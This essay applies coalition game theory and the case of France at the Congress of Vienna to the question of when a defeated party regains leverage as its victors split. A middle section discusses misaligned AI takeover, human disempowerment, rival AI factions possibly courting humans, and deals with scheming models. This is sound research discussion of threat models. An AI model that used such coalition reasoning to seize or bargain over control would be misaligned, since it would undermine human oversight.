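# When Victors Fall Out: How Defeated Parties Regain Leverage, and Whether Disempowered Humans Could

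## How a defeated party can gain from its victors' quarrel

A party that has lost a war can sometimes regain influence when the coalition that beat it splits and one side wants its help. The victors first disagree over the settlement, including who takes which territory, who pays and who leads. One side, too weak to prevail alone, then approaches the loser, which might ask in return for land, recognition, permission to rearm or a place at the conference table. In January 1815, at the Congress of Vienna, France allied itself with two of the powers that had just defeated it, against the other two. West Germany and Japan became American allies within ten years of the 1945 surrenders.

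Many defeated parties regain no leverage even when their conquerors quarrel, so the question is why some do. A more speculative question is whether people who had lost control of the world to AI systems could regain some of it if those systems fell out with one another.

The *victorious coalition* is the group of allies that won the war and now divides the gains. A *winning coalition* is any group that together holds more than half of the total strength, whether or not it has fought anyone. A *swing partner* is a party whose choice of side decides which of two rival camps prevails. A loser can become a swing partner only through its *residual assets*, which are what it still holds after defeat, such as troops, territory, industry, knowledge or legal standing. How much it can demand depends on its *outside option*, which is what it can get if it refuses the deal on offer. Since the reward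 often comes later than the help, both sides need a *credible commitment*, which is a promise that others have reason to believe the promiser will keep once keeping it becomes burdensome.

### Two equal rivals and a weaker third

In the 1950s the sociologist Theodore Caplow classified groups of three by the relative strength of their members and tried to predict who would side with whom. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, put Caplow's theory into mathematical form. One of Caplow's types fits a defeated party and two quarrelling victors. If the loser, A, has a strength of 1 and the victors, B and C, have 2 each, a winning coalition needs 3 of the total of 5. Any two of the parties can reach that together, but none can alone.

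For each possible line-up, Shenoy counts how many other parties each party controls. A party in a winning coalition controls the coalition's weaker members and every party not in a winning coalition. Each party's share of power is its count divided by the sum of all parties' counts.

| Line-up | A (strength 1) | B (strength 2) | C (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody combines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A joins B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
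| A joins C | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| B joins C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three combine | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

B and C each do better with A than with each other. A is an attractive partner partly because it is weak, since B would dominate A, whereas C would be B's equal. In the bottom row, A belongs to the coalition but has no power, because B and C together can win without it.

The result depends far more on the balance between the rivals than on the size of the loser. If B has a strength of 3 and A and C have 1 each, B has a majority alone. A is as strong as before, but its support no longer affects the outcome. The German sociologist Georg Simmel had already stated the rule in words in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902). The third party needs only enough strength to tip the balance, which is very little when the rivals are nearly equal. Simmel's example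 was a small parliamentary party that dictates terms to two large ones.

A defeated party can lose leverage when the victors have other potential partners. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani, 2026) describes a larger example from the political scientist William Riker, whose 1962 book brought game theory into the study of coalitions. Two camps of 48 players each compete for five unattached players, and 51 players make a majority. Each camp needs three of the five, so it can replace any one recruit who asks too much. Riker added that it helps the five if the camps cannot see which offers have been accepted, because each camp then tries to recruit more partners than it needs.

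### Four outcomes that look alike

When victors quarrel, the party they defeated can end up better off than expected in four different ways. Some depend on bargaining well, but it can also gain without bargaining.

A defeated party may simply have been lucky that its victors spared it for reasons of their own, in which case it keeps only what they choose to leave it. Germany after the First World War is an example, at least in the political scientist James Davis's account in *Victims of Success?*. France wanted to annex the Saar and detach the Rhineland, but Woodrow Wilson's principles for the peace stood in the way. Germany lost its colonies and Alsace-Lorraine but stayed largely intact. If the Allies had needed German help against one another, we would expect them to have competed by making separate offers of a lenient peace. They didn't, and they set reparations at 132 billion gold marks.

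A loser can also exploit the quarrel without an ally or a deal. Simmel describes two rivals who hold each other in check while a third party makes a gain that one of them would otherwise have contested. A defeated state might rebuild its army while its former enemies watch each other's borders. But nobody owes it anything, and the gain is at risk as soon as the rivals are free to act against it.

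Being courted by one side is a stronger position, though not as strong as it sounds. In the earlier example of A, B and C, suppose that the disputed gains are worth 100, that any two parties can seize them and divide them as they like, and that B and C would split them evenly if they reconciled. C refuses to deal with A on any terms. If A turns B down, B settles with C for 50 and A gets nothing, so B can offer A just 5 with some confidence that A will accept. A may hold out for more, because B gains from any deal that leaves B with over 50, but A has no better offer elsewhere.

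A can get more if C bids too. If B offers A 5 and plans to keep 95, C would get nothing, so C offers A 10, and B then offers 15. The bidding can go on until A's share is close to 50, when B and C would each do just as well by settling with each other. A is no stronger than before and B needs it no more, but A can now refuse B and accept C. Only a party with two rivals bidding for it therefore has strong bargaining power and can, as Simmel puts it, "set his own conditions for the decision". Another essay on the sociology of rank, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, gives a peaceful example. Most English workers long saw no need for a labour party because the two great parties competed for their support, and choosing between them gave workers more influence than a separate party could have.

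The example also shows how fragile this leverage is. A can never get more than the rivals would lose by making peace, and if they make peace first, it gets nothing. Simmel compared the situation to a market. Shoppers are nearly independent of any one seller but wholly dependent on the sellers as a group, so a pact among the sellers immediately shifts the advantage to them. The third party must also be free to choose between the rivals. It may have no real choice if one rival's army occupies its territory, or if its own people would never accept an alliance with the other.

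### Where the views part

A defeated party can gain only if its victors split, the split comes in time, the loser still holds something that would tip the balance, and the parties can trust each other's promises. People who disagree about a defeated party's prospects usually disagree about one of these four conditions.

Scholars of international relations long took it for granted that victorious allies would split. Riker wrote that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". Davis sets out two usual explanations before attacking them. The first is that allies quarrel over the spoils because each fears that the others will gain more. The second is that once the common enemy is gone, the allies become the greatest remaining threats to one another. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* adds that a coalition built for fighting often contains members who could never have worked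 together in peacetime.

Riker's theory that winning coalitions shrink to the smallest winning size has less historical support than its popularity suggests. Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, calls his evidence from the coalitions of 1815, 1917 and 1945 anecdotal and finds that his proof holds only for a narrow class of games. Davis examined the great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945 and found that only one, the alliance against Nazi Germany, broke up roughly as the theory predicts. Other allies did fall out, but over principles. Prussia and Austria beat Denmark together in 1864 and fought each other two years later, and Davis interprets their dispute over the conquered duchies as a proxy for a deeper conflict over who would unify Germany and how.

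Davis's finding is not quite as discouraging as it looks, because whether the victors split matters more to the loser than why they do. But the Danish case shows that even a complete split may not help the loser. The powers that defeated Denmark went to war with each other, and the war did not return Schleswig or Holstein to Denmark.

When the rivals are nearly equal, even a small contribution from the loser is valuable, as the arithmetic above shows. But Simmel added that a third party relying on the possibility of joining one side, without actually fighting, needs considerable strength of its own, because the threat of fighting has much less effect than fighting does. His example was England, standing between France and Spain, and a disarmed and occupied country is much weaker than England was.

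Both sides have reason to doubt the other's promises. In Riker's example, the recruits collect what a camp promised them only if that camp wins, so they help first and are rewarded later, by a partner who by then needs them less. The partner, in turn, fears that a loser that recovers its strength may use it for revenge. Davis quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who explains that such fears are hard to remove because leaders cannot bind their successors, who may want different things. The two models in the next section differ partly in how much they let the parties anticipate such betrayals.

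A quarrel that comes too late can leave the loser without leverage even if other conditions are favorable, because its remaining assets rarely last. Victors disarm the loser, take over its industry and learn to do without whatever it used to supply. A loser that would have been a swing partner if the victors had quarreled in the year of its defeat may have nothing to offer them ten years later.

### How the question arises for AI

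A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An *AI takeover* would occur if such systems gained control of the world's decisive resources against human wishes. It need not kill everyone. *Disempowered humans* are people who survive but can no longer decide important outcomes against the will of AI systems. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates three conditions that "disempowerment" can cover: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build decent lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Disenfranchisement, which could happen even to people who live comfortably, is the closest parallel to losing a war.

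The analogy needs several AI systems of comparable power with conflicting goals, because a single dominant system would have no rival to quarrel with. Bales notes that in a world with several such systems, humans might ally with some against others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this hope is mistaken, mainly because powerful rivals can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than either can with a weaker outsider, so they reach terms that exclude the outsider however much they dislike each other. (An AGI is an AI system with general abilities at or above the human level.) Bales raises a separate doubt, that sufficiently advanced systems would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Human help would then be useful to them only while AI capabilities stayed within a certain range, and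 Bales leaves open whether that range exists.

These arguments are mostly about people who still hold power. *Making deals with early schemers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a scenario in which a misaligned model never attempts a takeover, but a more capable successor, released in December 2028, leads to one. The essay suggests that the developers could have avoided this by paying the earlier model to reveal its misalignment and do useful safety work. In this scenario, humans run the company, own the machines and make the offer. *A Common-Sense Case* also assumes that humans supervise the AI systems and decide where and how to run them.

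After a takeover, the roles would reverse, with an AI faction having to make the offer and humans deciding whether to accept it with whatever they had left. Not all arguments about the earlier situation would still apply. Bales points out that an AI system using force would risk retaliation, because humans could try to shut it down with the help of the AI systems they still controlled. A successful takeover would remove most of that risk. Redwood Research worries that a powerful AI that always wants more resources would ignore human offers and try to seize everything. Once humans have lost, that same desire might help them slightly, since two systems that each want everything have more to fight about. The argument about speed of negotiation still applies almost unchanged, and may even be stronger, because humans would no longer choose the conditions under which the AI systems deal with each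 other.

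## Two models of when victors need the loser

In 1957 the American political scientist Morton Kaplan published *System and Process in International Politics*, which sets out the rules that great powers follow when a balance of power among them lasts. One rule is that the victors in a war should let a defeated great power return as an acceptable partner, or else raise a lesser state to take its place. This rule covers only the powers Kaplan called essential, roughly the handful of large states on which the balance depends. *Theoretical systems and political realities*, the economist Kenneth Boulding's review of the book, quotes another rule, which is to "stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential national actor".

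Kaplan's reason was that no great power can tell whose help it will need next. In his model, alliances are short and follow current interests, so an enemy in one war is a plausible ally in the next, and a victor that destroys it loses a potential partner. Kaplan (1961), in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, describes a statesman who must choose between taking as much as possible now and holding back to preserve "future alliance potential". Kaplan's balance also needs at least five essential powers. In such a small system, a change in one part, such as the loss of a power, often affects the whole, whereas a change in one market may not affect the rest of an economy.

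This rule gives a defeated power only limited protection. Victors who want a fifth power can promote a different one, and a state that isn't essential has no claim to readmission. Boulding objected that Kaplan never explained how a state becomes essential or why states would accept the rules. He remarked that Poland in the eighteenth century "clearly did not make the club". Without an independent test, analysts risk calling states essential simply because they survived.

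The other half of Boulding's objection is about motives. *Balance of Power, Bipolarity and other Models of International Systems* (Kaplan, 1957) bases its approach on systems theory, which studies how the parts of a whole keep it going. But a rule can be good for the whole system and bad for the state that follows it. A victor that spares the loser gives up territory, and the loser may later help any of the victor's rivals.

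Kaplan conceded in 1961 that nobody had yet built a game model from which his conclusions followed. Computers of the time could not work through every possible strategy, so he and two colleagues designed a table game to see what human players would do. He also asked whether reason alone would force a system made up entirely of "power-mad" dictatorships to adopt the rules of the balance of power.

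### A model of threats and counterthreats

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook gave an answer in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986). Each state in their model holds some amount of a single resource, which states both want and fight with. The total is fixed, so one state's gain is always another's loss. Any coalition with more than half can take everything from the rest. The states are about as single-minded as Kaplan's dictatorships, wanting first to survive and then to hold as much as possible. They have no friends, principles or grudges, and they know exactly what everyone else holds.

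In this model, no state will knowingly help another get more than half, because a state with more than half could absorb its helper. A state with exactly half has as much as the others will let it have. It can't defeat all of them together, and they can't defeat it, because they also hold exactly half.

A *threat* is a proposal by a winning coalition to enrich its members at the expense of the other parties. The targets can respond with a *counterthreat*, a rival proposal that would leave them better off and that some of the threatening parties would like at least as well as the threat. The counterthreat is *viable* if the threatening parties cannot undo it with another offer.

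Niou and Ordeshook's example has five states holding 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, a total of 300. If the three largest agree to divide up one of the states with 40, the victim can offer 30 units to the largest state, which would then have 150, exactly half. The largest state then has no reason to continue the attack, because its partners would never let it go above 150. The two states with 50 can't continue alone either, since all the states other than the largest now hold only 150 between them, so the victim survives with 10 units.

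Whether a state can escape in this way depends on whether any other state could need it. A *minimum winning coalition* is a winning coalition that stops winning if any one member leaves. A party is *essential* if it belongs to at least one minimum winning coalition. All five states in the example are essential, because the state with 120 can't reach a majority alone but can reach it with any one of the others. Theorem 1 of the 1986 paper is that all parties survive if and only if all of them are essential.

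One direction of the theorem is easy to see. If a party is inessential, every winning coalition that includes it would still win without it, so the others can leave it out and divide its resources. The party also can't save itself by giving another state enough to reach half of the total while keeping something for itself. If it could, the two would together hold more than half. They would then be a minimum winning coalition, and the party would be essential.

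Conversely, an essential party can always approach at least one group that would win only with its help. If one state is already close to half, the endangered party can offer that state concessions to stop. Otherwise, the endangered party has to propose a joint attack on someone else.

The theorem addresses Boulding's complaint because it defines "essential" by arithmetic, without reference to who survived. It also answers Kaplan's question about dictatorships. States that care only about themselves, and not about the balance, will still spare every essential party, because the endangered party makes one of its attackers a better offer.

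A state can survive and still lose most of its resources, as the victim in the example did when it gave up three quarters of what it had. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, distinguish between system stability, in which no state disappears, and resource stability, in which no state's holdings change either. They conclude that both are possible, but that being essential guarantees a state only survival.

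### Three victors and one loser

Suppose A, B and C have won a war against D. (The letters are reassigned here, so A is now a victor.) A has 100 units of strength, B has 90, C has 80, and the defeated D has 30. The total is 300, so a winning coalition needs more than 150. Any two victors can reach that, but D can't reach it with only one victor, since even A and D together have just 130. D and two victors would win, but the two victors would also win without D. D is therefore in no minimum winning coalition, which makes it inessential, and Niou and Ordeshook's theorem implies that the victors can divide its 30 units among themselves. The process then stops, because each of the three victors is essential to the others.

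D becomes essential if the balance among the victors changes, even though D itself still has 30 units. Suppose A has 130, B has 80 and C has 60, so the total is still 300. The minimum winning coalitions are now A with any one of the others, and B, C and D together. D is a swing partner in any contest between A and the pair of B and C. A and D have 160 together. B and C have only 140, which isn't enough to beat A, but with D they have 170. If all three victors turn on D, it can give A 20 units, which brings A to 150, and keep 10.

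The Shapley-Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures how often a party is decisive. If the four parties join a coalition one at a time, one party's arrival turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one, and that party is the pivot. A party's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is the pivot.

Four parties can arrive in 24 orders. D is the pivot when it arrives second after A (A, D, B, C and A, D, C, B) or third after B and C (B, C, D, A and C, B, D, A). That is 4 of the 24 orders, or 1/6. B is also the pivot in four orders, when it arrives second after A or third after C and D. B has 80 units and D has 30, but B's extra 50 units would not turn any losing coalition into a winning one.

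| Strengths of A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 130, 80, 60, 10 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 130, 80, 60, 30 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The middle row shows the smallest D that still matters when A, B and C have 130, 80 and 60 units. D needs at least 10 units, the gap between A and the combined strength of B and C. If D has less than 10, B and C outweigh A and D combined, and D cannot change the result. With exactly 10, D can side with A to force a tie, so B and C need D for a majority.

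Above 10 units, D can also form a majority with A, so its index rises to 1/6 and stays there until D reaches 110 units. A loser with 11 units is the pivot as often as one with 100, so victors who disarm D from 100 units to 11 remove most of its strength without lowering its index. If they take away two more units, no victor gains anything by allying with D.

The index is not a reliable forecast of what D would get, because it treats every order as equally likely, although B may well approach C long before either would consider D. It also gives D the same score with 30 units as with 12, even though the smaller D is more vulnerable. If the victors threaten D when it has 30 units, it can win A over by giving it 20 and keep 10. If D has 12, the total is 282 and A needs 11 more units to reach half, so D would be left with 1.

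### A model in which nobody returns

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, D worries about the immediate attack. It might also worry about what its new partners will do to it after they win. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin focus on this second worry in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They had in mind dictatorships and juntas, where people who lose a power struggle are often jailed, exiled or shot. One of their examples is Stalin's Politburo.

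Each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's current power can expel the rest. Expelled members never return, and their power is lost. The remaining members share a prize in proportion to their power, so everyone would like to belong to the weakest group that can last. No one can make a binding promise not to expel a partner later.

The central concept is the *self-enforcing coalition*, in which no subgroup can profitably expel the rest and then hold together itself. With simple majorities, a coalition of two is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal in power, because otherwise the stronger can expel the weaker. A coalition of three holds together as long as its strongest member has less power than the other two combined. Any two members could then expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it knows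 it would be expelled next.

With strengths of 130, 80, 60 and 30, there are four possible trios:

- A, B and C hold together, because A's 130 is less than the 140 of B and C.
- A, B and D do not, because A's 130 exceeds the 110 of B and D.
- A, C and D do not, because A's 130 exceeds the 90 of C and D.
- B, C and D hold together, because B's 80 is less than the 90 of C and D.

The two trios that hold together also have a majority of the original 300 units, so either could take over. B and C are in both and can choose between them. A has 130 units and D has 30, so B and C would each get a larger share of the prize with D. B would get 47 percent (80/170) with D, compared with 30 percent (80/270) with A, and C would get 35 percent compared with 22 percent. So B, C and D combine and expel A, the strongest of the four. D gets about 18 percent of the prize, compared with 10 percent if all four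 had stayed together.

D is safe afterwards because C needs it as protection from its own ally, B. B and C could easily expel D, since they have 140 of the remaining 170 units, but C would then be alone with B, which is stronger.

D can provide that protection only if C and D together outweigh B, which means that D must have more than 20 units. (The model rules out exact ties.) If D has 15, C can no longer rely on it, the trio of B, C and D would not last, and the only lasting majority is A, B and C. They expel D and then stay together, because with 130, 80 and 60 units none of them can safely turn on another. The same three victors would have split if D had 30 units, so a loser of the right size can cause the split that benefits it.

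The two thresholds measure different gaps. Niou and Ordeshook's 10 units are the gap between A and the pair of B and C, the two camps between which D could tip the balance. The 20 units in the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues are the gap between B and C, inside the camp that D would join. This suggests that the victors would disagree about how far to disarm D, because A gains and B and C lose if D falls below 20 units.

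At strengths of 100, 90, 80 and 30, D does better under the second model than under the first, so the second is not just a harsher version of the first. Under the second model, all four trios hold together and have a majority, and the weakest is B, C and D, with 200 units. B and C could beat A without D, with 170 units against 100, but they still include D because C would not risk being left alone with B.

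| Strengths of A, B, C, D | Niou and Ordeshook | Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 30 | A, B and C can eliminate D | B, C and D expel A |
| 130, 80, 60, 30 | All four survive | B, C and D expel A |
| 130, 80, 60, 15 | All four survive | A, B and C expel D |
| 130, 80, 60, 5 | A, B and C can eliminate D | A, B and C expel D |

Both models give the same result for D in the second and last rows. In the other two rows, what happens to D depends on how far ahead the victors look. The first model is the better guide if they consider only whether they can win without D, and the second is better if the weaker victors already fear the stronger ones.

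The assumption that nobody returns fits a Politburo, where a member who has been shot can't come back, better than a system of states. An occupying power can rebuild a country it has dismantled, as Kaplan's rule requires victors to do. If D can be rebuilt, C has less reason to insist on keeping it now, because C could agree to drop D and bring it back when B becomes dangerous. The chance of a later return would then weaken D's position today. The size of this effect depends on timing, because if rebuilding D takes five years, D can't help C against an attack by B next year.

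### When the assumptions fail

Both models assume that everybody knows how strong everybody is. Kaplan thought strength was one of the hardest things to establish in international politics. Economists can measure in money and firms can look at their profits, but he considered national capabilities even fuzzier than gross national product, and statesmen often estimate them differently.

Niou and Ordeshook's result holds even when estimates are quite far off. If B has 80, C has 60 and D has 30, D is essential whenever A has from 110 to 170. Statesmen who put A at 130 could have overestimated it by 20 or underestimated it by 40, and D would still be essential.

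The result of Acemoglu and his colleagues holds up despite mistakes about A, but it can easily fail if there are mistakes about B. If C believes that B has 95 units when it really has 80, C expects B to dominate any coalition with D and will prefer to stay with A and B. The same happens if C believes that D has 15 units when it has 30. D then has a reason to show C its strength, although doing so could also persuade C that D is planning revenge. A D that really has 15 units would also want to appear to have 30. So when information is poor, being strong enough to tip the balance still helps D but is no longer sufficient, because C also has to believe that D is that strong.

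A second assumption is that strength adds up. A's 130 and D's 30 make 160 only if the two can fight in the same place at the same time. A navy on one ocean and an army on another continent may be worth much less together than the sum of their strengths, and a factory adds nothing to a war that ends before its first delivery. *The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) extended the earlier theory to cover geography, the costs of war, preventive war and the growth of resources. D's leverage depends on the strength it can bring to the particular quarrel, which may be well under its total. If only a quarter of its 30 units counted, it would fall below both thresholds.

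Attackers also tend to need more than a bare majority. Suppose that a coalition in the second model must have over 60 percent of the strength to expel anyone. B, C and D have 170 of 300 units, about 57 percent, so they can't expel A. The weakest lasting coalition with enough strength is now A, C and D, which has 220 units and expels B. A has 59 percent of that coalition's strength, just too little to expel C and D. D is on the winning side under either rule, but this modest change moves it from A's opponents to A's allies. Kaplan saw a similar limit in his own theory, which he thought could predict the kind of shifts in alliance that took place at the Congress of Vienna, but not which states would join which side.

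Niou and Ordeshook's result also depends on strength being transferable, because D saves itself by giving some of its strength to A. Land and gold can change hands, but skilled workers may leave, and a seized factory may never run properly again. If everything D gives to A arrives intact, D keeps 10 of its 30 units. If half is lost in the transfer, D has to give up almost 27 units and keeps about 3. If two thirds is lost, D has to give up everything. A loser whose main assets are knowledge or legal standing would therefore have to satisfy A some other way, such as by working for it.

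In the second model, everyone keeps their own power and the winners share a separate prize, so its explanation of why C wants D around would apply equally well to a loser whose assets nobody can confiscate. Real victors do take over some of what their enemies had, which would add a complication. If B, C and D could absorb A's 130 units, they would also have to agree on a division that left nobody with more than 150 of the total of 300. B starts with 80, so it could take at most 70.

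Boulding complained more broadly that game theory mostly dealt with contests in which one party wins what another loses, which he thought were very rare in social life. War destroys some of the prize, so in the second model B, C and D each gain from expelling A only if the fight destroys less than 43 percent of it, the share A would otherwise have had. For A, B and C to gain from expelling D, the fight must destroy less than 10 percent, because D's share is only 10 percent. The prospect of a destructive war therefore protects a small loser, because the others would gain little by attacking it. It doesn't give the loser any influence, and if war would be destructive enough to prevent an attack on A as well, B and C no longer need D's help.

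The last assumption is that states can change sides freely. Kaplan doubted that anyone could easily tell whether a state had acted on strategy, ideology or pressures at home, and Boulding mocked popular talk of "America" and "France" as if they were single beings with loves and hatreds. Governments answer to parties, armies and voters, some of whom may have spent years fighting the proposed ally. Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths of 130, 80, 60 and 30, and D's people would never accept an alliance with A. Without the coalition of A and D, D's Shapley-Shubik index falls from 1/6 to 1/12. It falls by the same amount if D could ally with A but either B or C refuses to ally with D.

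In the first model, if D can't deal with A, it also loses its best defence, which was to buy A off. It has to rely on B and C, which no longer need to offer D more than A would. In the second model, D's hatred of A does no harm, because D was going to join B and C anyway. D would be ruined if B or C refused to deal with it, because the only lasting majority would then be the one among the three victors.

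Free movement between sides has a drawback for D too, since a partner that can freely join it can also freely leave. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, examined this problem with a new version of their model in which no outside authority enforces agreements. They claimed only that a balance of power can still preserve every state in at least one abstract world, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Acemoglu and his colleagues also assume no outside enforcement, and in their model an ally keeps its word only while breaking it would put the ally itself in danger. By that standard, D should trust the victor that would be in danger without it more than the victor that promises it the most.

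## France at the Congress of Vienna

Napoleon abdicated in April 1814, and on 30 May the four great powers that had defeated him (Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia) made peace with France. Seven months later, Austria and Britain signed a secret alliance with France because they feared a war with Prussia and Russia. France's new king, Louis XVIII, came from the family that had lost the throne in the Revolution. His foreign minister, Talleyrand, had served Napoleon and then led the provisional government that replaced him.

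### The allies' plan to decide alone

The four allies had publicly promised a congress at Vienna, and nearly every state in Europe sent delegates, but the allies never meant to let them decide anything important. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) quotes a secret article of the May peace under which the four would dispose of the conquered territories "among themselves". On 22 September 1814, the day before Talleyrand arrived, their ministers agreed in writing to settle the territorial questions first and inform France and Spain afterwards. They foresaw that France might regain leverage by exploiting their disagreements, and according to Charles Webster's *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, they wanted to prevent this.

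Talleyrand began by attacking the procedure. On 30 September he refused to consider a document that still called the four powers "Allies", and demanded that the whole Congress meet at once, since he hoped to lead the smaller states there. He won some procedural concessions. The steering committee grew from six powers to eight, and the four never got official recognition as its inner cabinet. But the full Congress never met, and the four went on discussing territory in private interviews and letters. Talleyrand took no part in those talks during October and November.

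The most difficult question was Poland. Tsar Alexander I of Russia occupied the Duchy of Warsaw, which Napoleon had created from Polish land once held by Prussia and Austria. Alexander wanted to make it a Polish kingdom with himself as king. Prussia claimed all of Saxony as compensation for the Polish land it would lose, arguing that the Saxon king had stayed with Napoleon too long. Both claims would harm Austria by putting Russia in Cracow and Prussia in Dresden, close to Austria's northern frontier.

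### How the allies fell out

Viscount Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, cared more about Poland than about Saxony. He wanted a centre of Europe strong enough to resist both Russia and France, so he needed Austria and Prussia to work together. Under his plan, Prussia would receive Saxony in return for joining Austria and Britain in opposing Alexander over Poland. The Prussian chancellor, Prince Hardenberg, asked for the offer in writing on 9 October, and Castlereagh agreed almost immediately. Prince Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, hesitated until 22 October and then made his consent conditional on success in Poland.

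The three ministers intended to warn Alexander that no power would recognise his Polish gains. They chose to do it while the three eastern monarchs were visiting Buda, in Hungary, where Castlereagh would not be present. Alexander responded by berating Metternich and Hardenberg in front of their own sovereigns. The Austrian emperor stood firm, but King Frederick William III of Prussia gave way at once. Hardenberg had to follow his king against his own judgment, and Castlereagh's plan failed the first time it was tried.

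Metternich then withdrew the offer of Saxony because Prussia had not done its part. Prussia now relied on Russia to get Saxony, while Austria, having lost the argument over Poland, was even less willing to give way on Saxony. On 10 December Metternich formally refused to let Prussia absorb the kingdom. Hardenberg retaliated by showing Alexander the confidential letters Metternich had written to him, and Alexander tried to have Metternich dismissed.

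On 16 December Metternich formally proposed joint action to Talleyrand. Talleyrand replied in writing with a lofty defence of Saxony's rights, but Webster describes him as very accommodating in private. His one firm request concerned Naples, where Joachim Murat, Napoleon's brother-in-law, was still king.

Murat had been a swing partner himself. In January 1814 he deserted Napoleon in return for an Austrian guarantee of his throne, which led to the collapse of the French position in northern Italy. Less than a year later, Metternich and Castlereagh were searching their archives for a way out of their commitments to him, and they asked the French government for proof that he had been treacherous. This gave France reason to doubt any promise the same two men might make to it.

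Castlereagh made one more attempt to mediate without French help. He also proposed a commission to count the people living in the disputed territories, because the two sides could not agree on how many there were. Talleyrand made a French seat on the commission a condition of his continued support, and he got one.

The four powers began formal conferences on 29 December, and Castlereagh and Metternich demanded that Talleyrand be admitted. Everyone present knew that this would end Prussia's hope of getting all of Saxony. Hardenberg objected and said Prussia would treat a refusal to recognise its rights in Saxony as a declaration of war. Prussia was already preparing its army and fortifying Dresden. According to Webster, the Prussians were in a hurry because they knew Alexander's support was weakening.

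### The treaty of 3 January 1815

Castlereagh drafted the alliance in his own hand. His instructions from London, dated 27 November, were not to involve Britain in a war over anything then under discussion at Vienna. But on 1 January he learned that Britain had made peace with the United States, which would free troops for Europe. He signed the treaty two days later with Metternich and Talleyrand.

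The main terms were these:

- If another power attacked one of the three, the other two would come to its aid within six weeks.
- The treaty set the force at 120,000 infantry and 30,000 cavalry.
- Britain, which had a small army, could hire foreign troops instead, or pay £20 a year for each missing infantryman and £30 for each missing cavalryman.
- None of the three would make a separate peace.
- The Treaty of Paris, the peace of May 1814, would continue to govern frontiers, and Holland's acquisition of the Low Countries had special protection.
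- Bavaria, Hanover and the Netherlands could join.

The frontier clause was meant to stop France from using the alliance to expand. Even if France fought beside Austria and Britain and won, it could not claim the land it had given up in May. Castlereagh also warned his partners that he still intended Prussia to have a considerable part of Saxony. Talleyrand accepted the draft without changes.

It is hard to show that French troops would have decided a war. Slantchev gives the size of each army in 1816: 800,000 men for Russia, 255,000 for Britain, 220,000 for Austria, 132,000 for France and 130,000 for Prussia. On those figures, Russia alone had more than half of the troops, so France would not have been an essential party. But Russia's army was less ready than its size suggests, and Talleyrand reported that Alexander had boasted of only 200,000 men in the Duchy of Warsaw. Many British soldiers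 were still in America. Against Prussia and those 200,000 Russians, a combined 330,000 men, Austria would have had 220,000 alone and 352,000 with France. This calculation is only illustrative because it mixes figures from different years, but it suggests why a medium-sized army nearby could be worth having.

The treaty had an effect within days. Hardenberg told Castlereagh privately that he would yield. Alexander, who had heard rumours, asked Castlereagh whether an alliance existed, and the reply must have left him in little doubt. Alexander's delegates then worked hard for a settlement. On 9 January all four powers agreed to admit France, and the Committee of Five met for the first time on 12 January.

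The alliance probably explains only part of the outcome. In December Alexander had offered to return a district of Galicia to Austria, and before the end of the month he told the Austrian emperor that he wanted a friendly settlement. Slantchev points out that Alexander had already secured what he wanted in Poland and had no reason to risk it for Prussia, his junior partner. The treaty therefore put pressure on Prussia just as its protector was losing interest in the dispute.

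### What France gained and what it did not

| Question | Result for France |
|---|---|
| Place among the great powers | A full seat on the Committee of Five |
| Diplomatic isolation | Ended by a defensive alliance with Austria and Britain |
| Saxony | The king kept his throne, Dresden and Leipzig, but lost much of his land |
| Poland | Russia kept most of the Duchy of Warsaw |
| Naples | No firm promise about Murat when the treaty was signed |
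| French territory | No gain |

The seat on the Committee of Five was the most valuable of these gains. That committee worked out the territorial terms of the final settlement and met 41 times, while the formal committee of eight powers met nine times over the same period before it gathered to sign. Once Talleyrand had joined the Committee of Five, he stopped asking for a general congress and stopped talking about the rights of small states.

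Its seat did not give France control over the result, even on Saxony. When Talleyrand and Metternich tried to keep as much of Saxony as possible from Prussia, Castlereagh refused to endanger peace for "two or three hundred thousand subjects more or less". He still wanted a strong Prussia and had opposed Prussia only when it tried to dictate terms. Webster puts Prussia's eventual share at about two-fifths of Saxony, with 850,000 inhabitants, and Slantchev puts it at half.

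The settlement also left France worse off on its own border. Prussia did not get all of Saxony, so it received most of the left bank of the Rhine as compensation. Castlereagh was delighted, since this gave Germany a better defence against France. Neither he nor Talleyrand could have foreseen that these lands would become the basis of Prussia's industrial growth some fifty years later.

An alternative might have suited France better. In December the Prussians had discussed giving the king of Saxony a new realm on the left bank of the Rhine, including Luxemburg, Trier and Bonn, so that Prussia could have the whole of Saxony. France would then have had a weak neighbour that it could probably have dominated. Castlereagh opposed the idea for that reason, and when some Prussians revived it in January, Talleyrand helped Castlereagh defeat it.

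### Talleyrand's skill or the allies' deadlock

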